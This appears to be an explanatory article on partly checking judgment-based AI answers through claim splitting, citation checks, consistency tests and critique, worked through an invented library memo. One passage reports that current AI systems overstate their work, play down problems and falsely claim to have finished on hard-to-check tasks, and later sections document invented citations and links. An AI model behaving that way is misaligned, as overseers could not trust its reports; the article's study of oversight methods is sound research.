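# Partly checking answers that rest on judgment: claim splitting, citation checks, consistency tests and critique

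## What a soft answer contains and what a partial check can show

People ask AI language models many questions whose answers depend on judgment, such as whether a town should close a library or what conflicting medical studies show overall. These answers can be good or bad, but no agreed test settles whether they are right. They are soft answers, in contrast to crisp ones such as a sum or a working program.

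Partial checking means testing the parts of a soft answer that can be tested, then deciding how far the results bear on the rest. It mostly relies on four methods. Claim splitting means rewriting the answer as short statements that somebody can judge one at a time. In a citation check, the checker opens each source and reads whether it supports the sentence attached to it. In a consistency test, the checker asks the model that wrote the answer (the author) related questions and looks for replies that cannot all be true. In critique, another model (the critic) is instructed to find faults in the answer. Every method also needs a judge, the person or model that decides whether a statement passes or an alleged fault is real.

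### Crisp and soft tasks

AI safety researchers mostly say "fuzzy" instead of "soft". In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. They take the idea from Jan Leike, who has worked on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI and Anthropic. At the crisp end, which includes mathematical proofs and code with a good set of tests, success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. At the fuzzy end, it is hard even to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree.

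An answer can be soft for more than one reason. *benchmarking real work*, an essay on testing AI systems with everyday software tasks, separates tasks whose goal is unclear from tasks where the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether anyone has reached it. The library question has both problems. Townspeople want different things from a library, and even if they all wanted the same thing, the effects of a closure would take years to show. Some soft questions are still easy to judge. People can recognise a bus in a photograph, even though nobody can write down the rule for doing it. Bowkis and colleagues think the trouble lies with fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

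Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, offers a finer scale in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Some research only has to raise a number. Normal science has no single number to raise, but experiments and mathematics constrain it. Conceptual work, such as philosophy or futurism, relies mostly on thinking, and people who do it have a weak record of reaching agreement. Partial checking of a policy memo is possible only because the memo usually contains something of each: a budget figure, a claim about what happened elsewhere, and a ranking of one public good over another.

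For the benchmark *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals for AI safety research. They discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark kept only judgments that they called strongly confident. On the resulting 92 pairs, estimated human agreement was 77%, compared with 50% by chance. Claude Fable 5, a leading model from Anthropic, reached 60%. The labels are therefore unreliable even after that much care, which makes any measurement of a checking method against human verdicts on soft work unreliable too.

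Faults may also be more common where tests are missing. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger or harder tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. This is a practitioner's impression, not a controlled measurement. If it is right, a model's clean record on tasks that a program can easily check is a poor guide to the quality of its memos.

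### Proxies, coverage and two kinds of error

Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a situation where a truth exists but researchers usually cannot get at it, so they build proxies for it. A checkable proxy is a test that someone can apply to a soft answer and that is informative about the answer's quality but is not the same as quality. For example, a reader can check whether a cited budget contains the figure in the memo. A reader can also check whether the author gives the same probability on Monday and on Tuesday, but this test is less direct, since a forecaster can be consistent and still be wrong.

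Coverage is the share of an answer to which some check applies. It can be measured by the number of statements or by their importance to the conclusion, and the two measures can differ widely. Suppose an answer contains nineteen background facts with sources and one statement that argues for the recommendation. A citation check covers 95% of the statements but may cover almost none of what the reader will act on.

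Within the part that a check covers, two errors are possible. A false pass is a fault that the check accepts; a false alarm is a sound part that it rejects. Some made-up numbers show how the two interact. Suppose an answer contains 100 statements, 10 of them faulty, and suppose the check accepts 3 in 10 of the faulty statements and rejects 1 in 10 of the sound ones:

- It passes 84 statements, of which 3 are faulty. A pass therefore cuts the chance of a fault from 10% to just under 4%.
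- It rejects 16 statements, of which 9 are sound. More than half of the alarms are mistaken.

The check gives the right verdict on 88 statements out of 100, while a judge who accepts everything would be right on 90. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) correct for this when measuring how well models verify facts. They subtract the score for always giving the more common verdict, so when one candidate in ten is wrong, a verifier must beat 90% to count as useful. By that standard the check above is worse than accepting everything, yet it catches seven of the ten faults. Accuracy alone cannot settle which figure matters, because that depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with an unnecessary second look. For a memo that closes a public building, most people would accept a good many unnecessary second looks.

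### Whether checking is easier than producing

Partial checking can help only if judging a piece of work takes less skill or time than doing it. Leike makes the best-known case that it does in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), where he calls it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare telephones they could never build. His most telling example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper there takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, and two committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. This is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted about one paper in four at random would still agree on about 62% of papers. But the reviews contain some signal, and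 reviewing takes about a hundredth of the time that writing does.

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, calls the same idea the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some things take longer to check than to produce. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet can be described in one sentence but takes years of study to test. Soft answers look like these last two cases. Wei adds that people can make checking easier by doing work in advance, as when a teacher prepares an answer key or a programmer writes tests. Nobody can prepare an answer key for a soft answer, but it is often possible to prepare something smaller, such as a list of figures and their sources.

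The measurements showing that checking an answer is easier than producing one come mainly from questions with crisp answers. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended mathematics, had three models judge the steps of their own solutions, and each model judged a larger share of its steps correctly than it had got right. The comparison is fair because a model that approved all its own steps would score exactly the share it had got right. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the tool calls, such as searches, that models made when looking for obscure information. On most of the tasks, checking an answer took fewer calls than finding it, and the gap widened as the tasks got harder.

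Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models could recognise a fact as correct before they could produce it. When the researchers trained the models on a changed answer, the models produced the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. A judge that works from memory could likewise accept a figure from a superseded budget.

Alignment researchers have long objected to the general principle that checking is easier than solving. The principle's formal support comes from NP, roughly the class of computational problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that many of these problems are hard to solve, but NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easier in general. For other problems, checking can be harder. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no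 procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. Leike himself lists exceptions, such as signatures, which are easier to write than to authenticate, and he leaves open whether code is still easier to check than to write when the reviewer isn't allowed to run it. Everyday experience may also mislead, because people tend to delegate work that they can check. Reviewing a paper feels easier than writing one partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every mistake.

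One reply is that a client does not have to accept hard cases. Someone who cannot tell whether a program halts can ask for another where the answer is obvious, just as a council can send back a memo without sources. The more important reply is that confirming a fault can be easier than finding it. In an example from Leike (2023), *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a bug in a large body of code is hard to find, but a person can confirm it with far less effort if a second model identifies the line and the input that breaks it. This holds even when certifying the whole program is infeasible.

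The reply is sound, but it defends a narrower claim than the original. A judge who confirms ten faults still can't be certain whether there is an eleventh, and an author who wants to deceive the judge needs only one fault to go unnoticed. The critic also has to find a fault before the judge can confirm it. The evidence on human judges is mixed. Leike's 2022 essay reports that critiques written by a model helped people find 50% more flaws in a task that was not hard for them. But in 2024 he described coding tasks where people could not run the code, and the benefit there was too small to distinguish from noise. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if the work were split into small pieces and AI systems debated it in front of them. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike wrote that his team had not made much progress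 on hard fuzzy tasks, despite devoting a good part of its 2025 research on AI-assisted oversight to them.

For partial checking the narrower claim is enough to start from. It does mean that a confirmed fault is stronger evidence than a pass.

### A memo about a library

The four methods are easier to compare on a single answer. The memo below, the town and all the figures are invented. A council has asked a model what to do about a small branch library, and the model recommends closing it. A critic can attack any of the memo's eight statements, so the table lists critique only where the other methods leave something substantial unchecked.

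| | Statement | Kind | Methods that can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visits to the branch fell 18% in five years (source given). | Fact | Claim splitting, citation check |
| 2 | The branch costs 240,000 a year (source given). | Fact | Claim splitting, citation check |
| 3 | A neighbouring town closed a branch, and lending at its main library did not fall (source given). | Fact | Claim splitting, citation check |
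| 4 | So few readers would be lost. | Inference | Critique; claim splitting only if statement 3 stays attached |
| 5 | There is a 70% chance that the main library absorbs the visits within two years. | Forecast | Consistency test, critique |
| 6 | The saving would pay for longer evening hours. | Calculation | Claim splitting, consistency test, critique |
| 7 | Longer hours matter more than a library within walking distance. | Value judgment | Consistency test and critique, neither of which can settle it |
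| 8 | Close the branch. | Recommendation | Consistency test, critique |

Statements 1 to 3 are easy to check by opening the source and looking for the number. For statement 3, this check establishes what happened in the neighbouring town but nothing about this one.

Statement 4 draws a conclusion from statement 3, as the word "so" shows. If claim splitting separates the two, the judge sees only an assertion with no source. A judge who sees both statements has to assess whether the conclusion follows. A critic can help here by pointing out that lending at the main library would also have held steady if every reader from the closed branch had stopped borrowing.

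No document can confirm the 70% in statement 5. A checker can ask the author for the probability that the main library does not absorb the visits, which should be 30%, or the probability that it does so within one year, which cannot exceed 70%. But an author may get both right and still have no basis for the 70%. Waiting to see what happens does not help much either, because a 70% forecast is compatible with either outcome.

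Readers can't redo the arithmetic in statement 6 because the memo never gives the cost of longer hours. Claim splitting reveals the missing figure, and the author may be able to supply it if asked. A critic might add that the savings from closing a branch may differ from its cost, for instance if the town keeps the staff.

Statement 7 is a value judgment. Bowkis and colleagues warn that when people break a fuzzy task into parts, some of the parts will be fuzzy too, and say that the exercise is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole. A consistency test can show whether the author still ranks opening hours above walking distance when the question concerns a different town with many elderly residents, but not whether that ranking is correct. The council gets a clear view of the trade-off, which is its own to make. Statement 8 rests on all of this. A checker can ask the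 author for the case for keeping the branch open and see whether the advice changes with the wording, and a critic can argue the other side.

The memo also omits the fact that the branch is the only place in the area with free internet access. Because the memo has no sentence about this, the table has no row for it, and claim splitting and citation checks have nothing to work on. A questioner might happen to uncover it by asking who uses the branch and for what, and a critic might raise it if the critic knows the town or thinks to ask. Checking has the least advantage over producing here. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) contrasts judging a given solution with writing out the full set of acceptable ones, and finds that models are worse at the writing, where they leave things out without saying so. Looking for a missing consideration is much more like the writing. Any councillor who was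 told about the internet access would see that it bears on the decision, but somebody has to think of it first.

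## Splitting an answer into claims and checking each

The memo's first statement is easy to check because it contains one figure and one source. Language models usually pack more into a sentence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split biographies written by ChatGPT into separate pieces of information and found an average of 4.4 per sentence. In 40% of the sentences, some pieces were supported and others were not. A judge who has to pass or fail such a sentence as a whole will be wrong about part of it either way.

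They rewrote the text as atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and judged each one against a chosen source, in this case Wikipedia. Later systems kept this method and added steps. A typical one selects the statements that can be true or false, splits them, restores the context each claim needs to stand alone, removes duplicates, retrieves evidence, judges each claim and adds up the verdicts. A model, called the splitter, usually does the early steps. The judge often receives only the finished claims, so it can't correct the splitter's mistakes.

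### Selecting the statements

Biographies are a convenient place to start because they consist mostly of specific facts that few people dispute. Even so, checking them isn't always clear-cut. Min and colleagues re-read 30 statements that annotators had marked as unsupported in biographies by PerplexityAI, a search-based assistant. Ten of the 30 were not plain factual errors: five were subjective, three were annotators' mistakes, one was irrelevant to the person, and one reflected an inconsistency within Wikipedia.

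A policy memo contains much more material of this kind, and whoever runs the check can keep it or filter it out. VeriScore (Song and colleagues, 2024) extracts only claims that evidence could settle. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), the splitter starts with a similar filter, keeping any checkable part of a sentence and discarding the rest. Claimify (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) also filters, and it runs the text through several stages to get clean claims. Magomere and colleagues object to the cost and delay that such pipelines add.

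Filtering prevents pointless warnings about statements that evidence can't settle. If a judge looks for evidence that longer hours matter more than having a library within walking distance, it will find nothing, or find somebody who happens to agree. But the score also leaves out any statement the filter removes. In the library memo, a strict filter would keep the three sourced facts and perhaps the calculation, so the memo could score 100% even though nobody had checked the forecast, the trade-off or the recommendation. A score after filtering means little unless the checker also reports which statements the filter removed.

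### Splitting and restoring context

The main choice is how finely to split the answer. Small claims let the judge locate an error and credit the rest, while larger claims keep the details that determine whether a statement is true. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates this with a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. If the splitter reduces this to "France has 64.5 million people", a judge may reject it after finding a figure that includes the overseas departments. If the splitter keeps the sentence whole, one wrong year makes the entire claim false. The paper's system keeps a core statement and attaches the date and territory as qualifiers, so the judge sees everything together but can mark a single part as wrong.

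Text also varies in density, and *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that a splitter given a fixed instruction handles this poorly. It proposes a splitter that learns when to split a claim and when to leave it whole.

Splitting tends to separate pronouns from the names they refer to. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Einstein's theory of relativity and his Nobel Prize, which is split into two claims, the second beginning with "He". Checking that every name in the original appears somewhere in the list would miss this problem, because Einstein's name is still in the first claim. The paper's system therefore also checks each claim separately and restores the missing name.

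Systems differ in when they rewrite text to remove ambiguity. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) splits the answer into claims and then rewrites each one, while VeriScore does both at once. Magomere and colleagues rewrite each sentence before splitting it, using the original question and the two sentences on either side. If the sentence is still ambiguous, the splitter can skip it. Otherwise, it lists the relations the split must preserve, such as cause, comparison and negation.

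The grammatical test that Tran and colleagues use to find compound claims flags adverbial clauses, including those that begin with "because", and their repair step splits the claim at that boundary. The test is fairly precise, wrongly flagging 4% of a sample of 200 claims, compared with 19% for a search for words such as "and" and "because". But in a soft answer, splitting a claim at "because" can hide an inference from the judge, just as separating statements 3 and 4 of the library memo would.

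A claim can also make sense on its own and still be too vague to check. To check "Visits to the branch fell 18% in five years," for example, a checker has to know whether a visit means a person through the door or a loan at the desk, which five years are meant, and whether the town has since revised its counts. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026, *SoK*) reviewed 121 works related to formal methods in fact-checking and found none that formally specifies how to put a claim into checkable form. Professional fact-checkers do this by hand, and someone checking a memo will probably have to do the same for the claims that matter most.

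The splitter can also change what a claim asserts. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes a text that gives the wrong birth date for Lanny Flaherty. If the splitter writes down the right date, the judge passes a claim that isn't in the text, and the text's error is scored as correct. To prevent this, Huang tests the list of claims against the original text before anyone looks for evidence. The claims should together cover the text, each should follow from it, and they should not repeat one another. All three tests are necessary. For example, a splitter that returns the text unchanged gets perfect scores for coverage and faithfulness, and fails only the test for distinct claims.

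For *VetScore* (2026), a system that checks long answers to veterinary questions, researchers compared 120 randomly chosen passages with the claims split from them and found faults in 11. Five of the faults slightly changed the meaning, three were incomplete splits, two were unresolved references, and one was a set of uninformative claims. Correcting them changed the score of an affected passage by 0.07 on average, and the average over all 120 passages by 0.006. This is reassuring for someone comparing models over thousands of answers, but less so for a council with one memo, where the recommendation may depend on one of the faulty claims.

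Tran and colleagues prove that their rule-based repairs cannot increase the number of compound claims, provided that the grammatical parser makes no errors. The proof does not extend to asking a model to fix its own list, since the model can create new compound claims while resolving old ones. Tran and colleagues allow only one such attempt.

### Removing duplicates and finding evidence

Every claim counts towards the score, so a splitter that restates the same true fact five times makes the answer look better than it is. Tran and colleagues remove a claim when its similarity in meaning to another claim reaches 0.92 on a numerical scale whose maximum is 1. Such a threshold needs care because two sentences that differ only in a date can score as very similar, and they may be a contradiction that the checker should catch. Liu and colleagues instead count each repeated core statement or qualifier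 once, and their scores agreed better with human scores when they did this.

The checker can look for evidence in a fixed collection, on the web or in the sources that the answer cites. The last option raises separate questions, which belong with citation checks. Min and colleagues defined support relative to a given source, not as truth in general, because sources conflict. SAFE, as *HalluLens* (2025) describes it, sent queries to Google Search and had GPT-3.5 read the results. In *FactAlign*, Huang and Chen (2024) replaced the web search with a copy of Wikipedia to save money and keep control of the material. Their counts of supported claims per answer correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, but their counts of unsupported claims correlated at only 0.82. The choice of collection so had a larger effect on the unsupported claims, which are the ones a checker is looking for.

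One reason may be that "unsupported" covers both claims that the source contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention. In 7 of the 30 rejections that Min and colleagues re-read, nothing in Wikipedia directly contradicted the statement. The annotators had read the whole page and found no mention of something that should have been there. Such an omission is decent evidence against a film credit for a well-known actress, but worthless against a claim about a small branch library, which no encyclopaedia covers. For a local memo, a judge that can answer "contradicted", "supported" or "no evidence" is therefore more useful than one that can only answer "supported" or "unsupported".

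Each claim also needs its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested this on PHEMEPlus, a collection of rumours from social media. Splitting raised the F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms, with 1 as the maximum) by 0.0625 when every sub-claim had its own matching evidence. The gain almost disappeared when every sub-claim had the evidence for the whole claim instead. On another dataset, MMM-Fact, adding noisy sub-claims without their own evidence lowered the score by 0.0672.

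### Judging each claim and adding up

The judge reads each claim with its evidence and gives a verdict. Magomere and colleagues pass a sentence only if every claim in it passes. This rule is strict, and it becomes stricter the more claims the splitter makes from a sentence. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound claims, and its errors are independent. A sound sentence then passes 90% of the time if the splitter makes two claims from it, 66% with eight, and 31% with 23.

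For a whole answer, most systems report a proportion instead. Factual precision, the score that Min and colleagues introduced, is the share of claims that the source supports. It gives every claim equal weight, so an error in a middle name lowers the score as much as an error in the annual cost of a library. (*VetScore* weights claims by risk instead.) It also ignores what the answer leaves out. Huang and Chen point out that a model could score very well by making a single high-confidence statement. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT declined to write roughly 14% of the biographies, and its score excluded them.

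SAFE's remedy was to set a number K of supported facts that a reader would want, and to measure recall against it. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. F1@K then combines the two:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If an answer has 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims and K is 64, its precision is 40/50, or 0.80, and its recall is 40/64, or 0.625. Its F1@64 is 0.70. An answer with five claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 5/64, or 0.08, so its F1@64 is 0.14.

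Published scores are comparable only if they use the same definition of recall. Huang and Chen's formula puts all claims in the numerator, supported or not, which gives a recall of 0.78 and an F1 of 0.79 on the same example. This rewards padding. Adding 14 false claims lowers F1 only from 0.79 to 0.77, compared with a drop from 0.70 to 0.63 when recall counts only supported claims.

The choice of K affects the score even more. *HalluLens* reports that GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of 2024, scored 95.0 out of 100 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Liu and colleagues decline to use recall because the choice of K is subjective. A deeper problem for soft answers is that F1@K counts an answer's facts without checking whether they are the right ones. If the library memo included ten more true facts about the building's history, its recall would go up even though it still left out the fact about internet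 access. VeriFact, a 2025 system that Liu and colleagues mention, measures recall against a list of reference facts drawn up by people and models. This is better, but the list can leave out the same fact.

### How accurate the scores are

Min and colleagues first used human annotators, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels. InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI scored 42.5%, 58.3% and 71.5%. These models are long out of date, but their precision was lower for facts that came later in the text, which is worth remembering when reading any long answer. The researchers then built an automatic version that estimated a model's score with an error of less than 2%.

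Liu and colleagues used current models such as Qwen3.5 and GLM-5 to check 157 of the old ChatGPT biographies and compared the results with the human scores. For their own system, the correlation was between 0.89 and 0.91, and the average error was about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. VeriScore's average error with the same models was close to 0.09. These errors look worse than the older figure, but the results are compatible because the older figure describes an average over many biographies, where errors in opposite directions cancel, and the newer ones describe a single biography. Someone judging a single memo should expect the larger error. If the check gives a score of 0.80, the human score could easily be 0.72 or 0.88, and biographies are much easier to check than policy.

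The splitter accounts for part of the uncertainty. Huang reports that Wanner and colleagues showed in 2024 that fact-checking results depend on how the splitter works. More recently, Magomere and colleagues compared splitters on six test sets of answers from ChatGPT, PerplexityAI and Microsoft Copilot. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the "supported" and "unsupported" verdicts.

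| Splitter | Claims per input | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions from Min and colleagues | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| VeriScore instructions | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| Magomere and colleagues, after training | 8.1 | 71.8 |
| Splitter that learns when to split | 1.7 | 65.9 |

The first three rows use the same small judge and splitters of the same size, so the six-point gap between the first and third comes from the splitting. The last row is less comparable because that system used other models. Still, splitters at both extremes did badly, and those that made about eight claims did better. The trained splitter learned from the judge's accuracy and a checklist of good claims, so it is fitted to that judge. A different judge may work better with larger or smaller claims.

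### Whether splitting helps at all

If a judge can read a whole claim, splitting may be unnecessary, and the evidence that it improves verdicts on short claims is mixed. *QuanTemp* (2024), a study of claims that involve numbers, found that splitting raised macro-F1 by 31.6%, although some claims were split too much and others too little. *MiniCheck* (2024) reported almost no change for GPT-4 when it judged two to four atomic facts instead of one claim, at two to four times the cost. *Think Right, Not More* (2025), also on numerical claims, found that splitting a claim into yes/no questions made verdicts worse. Some of the questions concerned side issues and led the model's reasoning off topic. The model already produced several lines of reasoning for each claim, and these covered its different aspects without splitting.

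Capable judges may now do much of the splitting themselves, at least when checking a single sentence, whereas weaker judges needed it done for them. A memo of several pages still has to be split, because the reader needs to know which statement failed.

Hu and colleagues (2025) catalogued the errors caused by splitting too aggressively, which Liu and colleagues summarise as omitting context, leaving claims ambiguous, cutting them too small or changing their meaning. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) tested one rigid form of splitting on three small open models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, using claims from four fact-checking datasets. The models first judged each claim directly and quoted the evidence. They then filled in slots for who, what, when, where, why and how, and scored each slot separately. Using slots lowered accuracy in ten of the twelve combinations of model and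 dataset. In the worst case, Gemma2-9B's accuracy on FEVER, a collection of short claims, fell from 88.7% to 61.1%.

The same experiment shows that judging claims whole is also unreliable. Dey and Collomosse used a separate model to test whether the quoted evidence implied the full claim. When the models judged claims whole, the evidence passed this test for only 30% to 69% of their "supported" verdicts. In one case the verdict was correct but the quoted passage gave a different date. Elsewhere one document covered the person and another the place, but no document described the event. A compound claim can therefore pass on evidence for only some of its parts. Splitting claims into slots improved the quoted evidence in nine of the twelve combinations, but made most of the verdicts worse.

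Their repair keeps the slots but goes back to the full claim before the final verdict. The model checks whether any passage supports or contradicts the claim as a whole, and changes the verdict accordingly. Across the ten combinations where splitting had reduced accuracy, this recovered 53% of the loss. With Gemma2-9B on FEVER, it brought accuracy back up to 78.7%, still ten points below judging the claim directly. The step can't restore a name or an action that the model failed to extract. A lighter repair, which Dey and Collomosse attribute to Wanner and colleagues (2025), is to show the judge each small claim together with its context.

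In the library memo, this would let the judge see statement 3 while assessing the inference in statement 4. No one has tested either repair on arguments of that kind, which are rare in fact-checking datasets.

### Claims that a solver can check

The numbers in an answer that rests on judgment can be checked more strictly than the rest of it. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) checks figures that language models calculate from company accounts. A model proposes the items, period, unit and formula that the question calls for. The system then takes the values from the company's filing, where every figure carries a machine-readable label in a format called XBRL. It accepts a formula only from a source independent of the answer, such as the question, the totals that the company declares in its filing, or a registry of standard financial measures. Z3, a program that decides whether a set of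 constraints can all hold at once, tests the answer against the values and the formula. If the system can't establish a value or a formula, it abstains.

One question asks for Apple's total operating expenses in 2025, with the total blanked out. The filing gives $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling and administration. An answer passes only if it is within $0.5 million of their sum, $62,151 million, which allows for rounding.

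Hall and colleagues wrote 600 such questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, got 92 wrong. VeriFin passed none of those 92 answers, while four other methods passed between 6 and all 92. VeriFin also rejected 46 correct answers and abstained on 7 of the 600 questions. Most of the false rejections came from errors made before the solver, Z3, ran, for example when the system checked a correct figure for 2025 against the accounts for 2026. Z3's logic was sound in such cases, but it rejected the right answer because it was given the wrong values.

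The 600 questions suit VeriFin unusually well, because they are built from totals that companies declare in their filings, and VeriFin takes many of its formulas from those same declarations. On 403 questions from another dataset, it again passed no answer that was known to be wrong, but it abstained on about a fifth of them even when the answers came from strong models. The benefit also shrinks as the model answering the questions improves. GPT-5.5 got only 3 of the 600 questions wrong. VeriFin caught all three but also rejected 37 correct answers, so more than nine in ten of its rejections were mistaken. An ordinary model judge passed only one of the three wrong answers.

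In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a related system on the answers that Hall and colleagues had released. They counted 96 wrong answers to the 600 questions, of which the system rejected 94, passed one and abstained on one. On a second set, where many questions depend on what a financial term means, it rejected only 11 of 22 wrong answers and passed four.

They also looked at 190 wrong answers from AI agents doing longer financial analyses. A model sorted the errors by their earliest cause, and no person checked its labels. It attributed 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, 32 to a wrong definition, method or interpretation, and only two to arithmetic or accounting. Redoing the calculations would therefore have caught almost none of these errors. In one case, an agent calculated that a division of Caterpillar, the machinery maker, brought in 19.1% of revenue.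 The arithmetic was correct, but the question called for a different total, which gives 17.5%.

On the full set of 357 analyses, the system passed 21 of the 190 wrong ones, compared with 120 for an ordinary model judge. But it also passed only 69 of the 167 correct ones. Its designers had derived its checks from the same 190 errors. These analyses are the closest either study comes to answers that rest on judgment. One of them reported that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations fall due after more than five years, called this the majority, and concluded that the schedule keeps short-term pressure on cash low. A program can establish that 43.3% is not a majority, but whether the schedule keeps the pressure low depends on Apple's other debts and on what counts as low.

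## Checking the citations

Once a checker has split an answer into claims, the obvious place to look for evidence is the sources the author cites. Checking a citation involves at least six separate questions, and a citation can do well on several and still fail another.

| Question | How to answer it | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look it up in a catalogue, database or web archive | A program, with a person for unclear matches |
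| Does the link open? | Request the page | A program, unless the site blocks programs or charges for access |
| Is the source on the topic? | Compare its subject with that of the statement | A model |
| Does the passage support the exact statement? | Compare figures, dates, scope and wording | A model for a first pass, a reader for statements that matter |
| Is the source reliable? | Look for retractions, and ask who produced it and how | A program for retractions, a reader for the rest |
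| Did the author use it? | Change or remove the source and run the author again | Only someone who can rerun the author |

### Whether the source exists

In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, a defence lawyer filed a brief that cited 60 court cases, 14 of which did not exist. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), he said he found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He never checked the citations himself. When the court ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and a later brief cited another case that did not exist. The judge entered a default judgment against his client in February 2026 and later made the lawyer pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

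A search for each case in a legal database would have exposed all fourteen. A US appeals court said much the same in *Dec v. Mullin*, where a lawyer had cited two nonexistent cases. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) notes that the court also criticised the opposing lawyers, who had missed them too. Expert readers often miss invented references because they read for the argument and don't look up every source. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) draws on a scan by GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text. The scan found 100 invented citations in 53 papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, although three to five reviewers had read each paper.

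The largest audit is in medicine. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues ran an automated check on nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). About one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The audit covered only references with an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, so it could not catch invented references without one. Practical Neurology adds that the researchers estimated how many of the flagged references were really fake, but not how many fakes they had missed, and that they could not determine the cause. Possible causes include careless use of AI and paper mills, which sell fake research.

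Looking up a citation still takes some judgment. *AI misuse of retracted literature* found that the titles ChatGPT invented in answers to questions on stem cell research were shortened or slightly altered versions of real ones. A program that accepts abbreviated titles will let some of these through, while a stricter one will reject real references that someone typed carelessly. A real reference can also have the wrong details. *AI-assisted peer review* cites an earlier study by Walters and Wilder in which GPT-4 invented 18% of its citations and made substantive errors in 24% of the real ones.

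### Whether the link opens

Most AI systems now search the web and cite pages by URL. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, requested each cited page and looked up the dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy, meaning the page had once existed, and as invented if it didn't.

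One study tested ten commercial systems on 100 research questions. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% were invented. Two of the systems were research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Together they invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. But Google's agent invented 13.3% and OpenAI's only 3.5%. Google's also supplied almost three quarters of the two agents' links, so their combined rate is weak evidence about research agents in general.

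Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but one source of error raises them, because a real page that nobody archived counts as invented if it later disappears. The figures for dead links don't have this problem. In a second test with expert questions from 32 fields, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in mathematics were dead, compared with 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from between 5% and 16% to below 1% for all three models in the main comparison, although a separate breakdown still lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as invented. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block programs. A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, did worse because it kept proposing links that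 the tool had already flagged. The tool also doesn't check what is on the page, so a model can pass the test by replacing a dead link with any page that opens.

### Whether the passage supports the statement

The usual measures of citation support come from ALCE, a benchmark introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023). ALCE scores citations automatically, using a model trained to decide whether one text implies another.

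- **Citation recall** is the share of statements that their cited passages, read together, fully support. A statement with no citation scores 0. (This is not the recall used in F1@K.)
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that count. A citation counts if its statement is fully supported and the citation is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if it does not support the statement alone and the other citations support the statement without it.

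Suppose part of the library memo has these citations:

| Statement | Sources cited | Recall | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the branch fell 18% in five years. | Annual reports for the first and last year; the fall shows only when a reader compares them | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| The branch costs 240,000 a year. | The town budget, which gives the figure, and a leaflet on local architecture, which does not | 1 | 1 of 2 |
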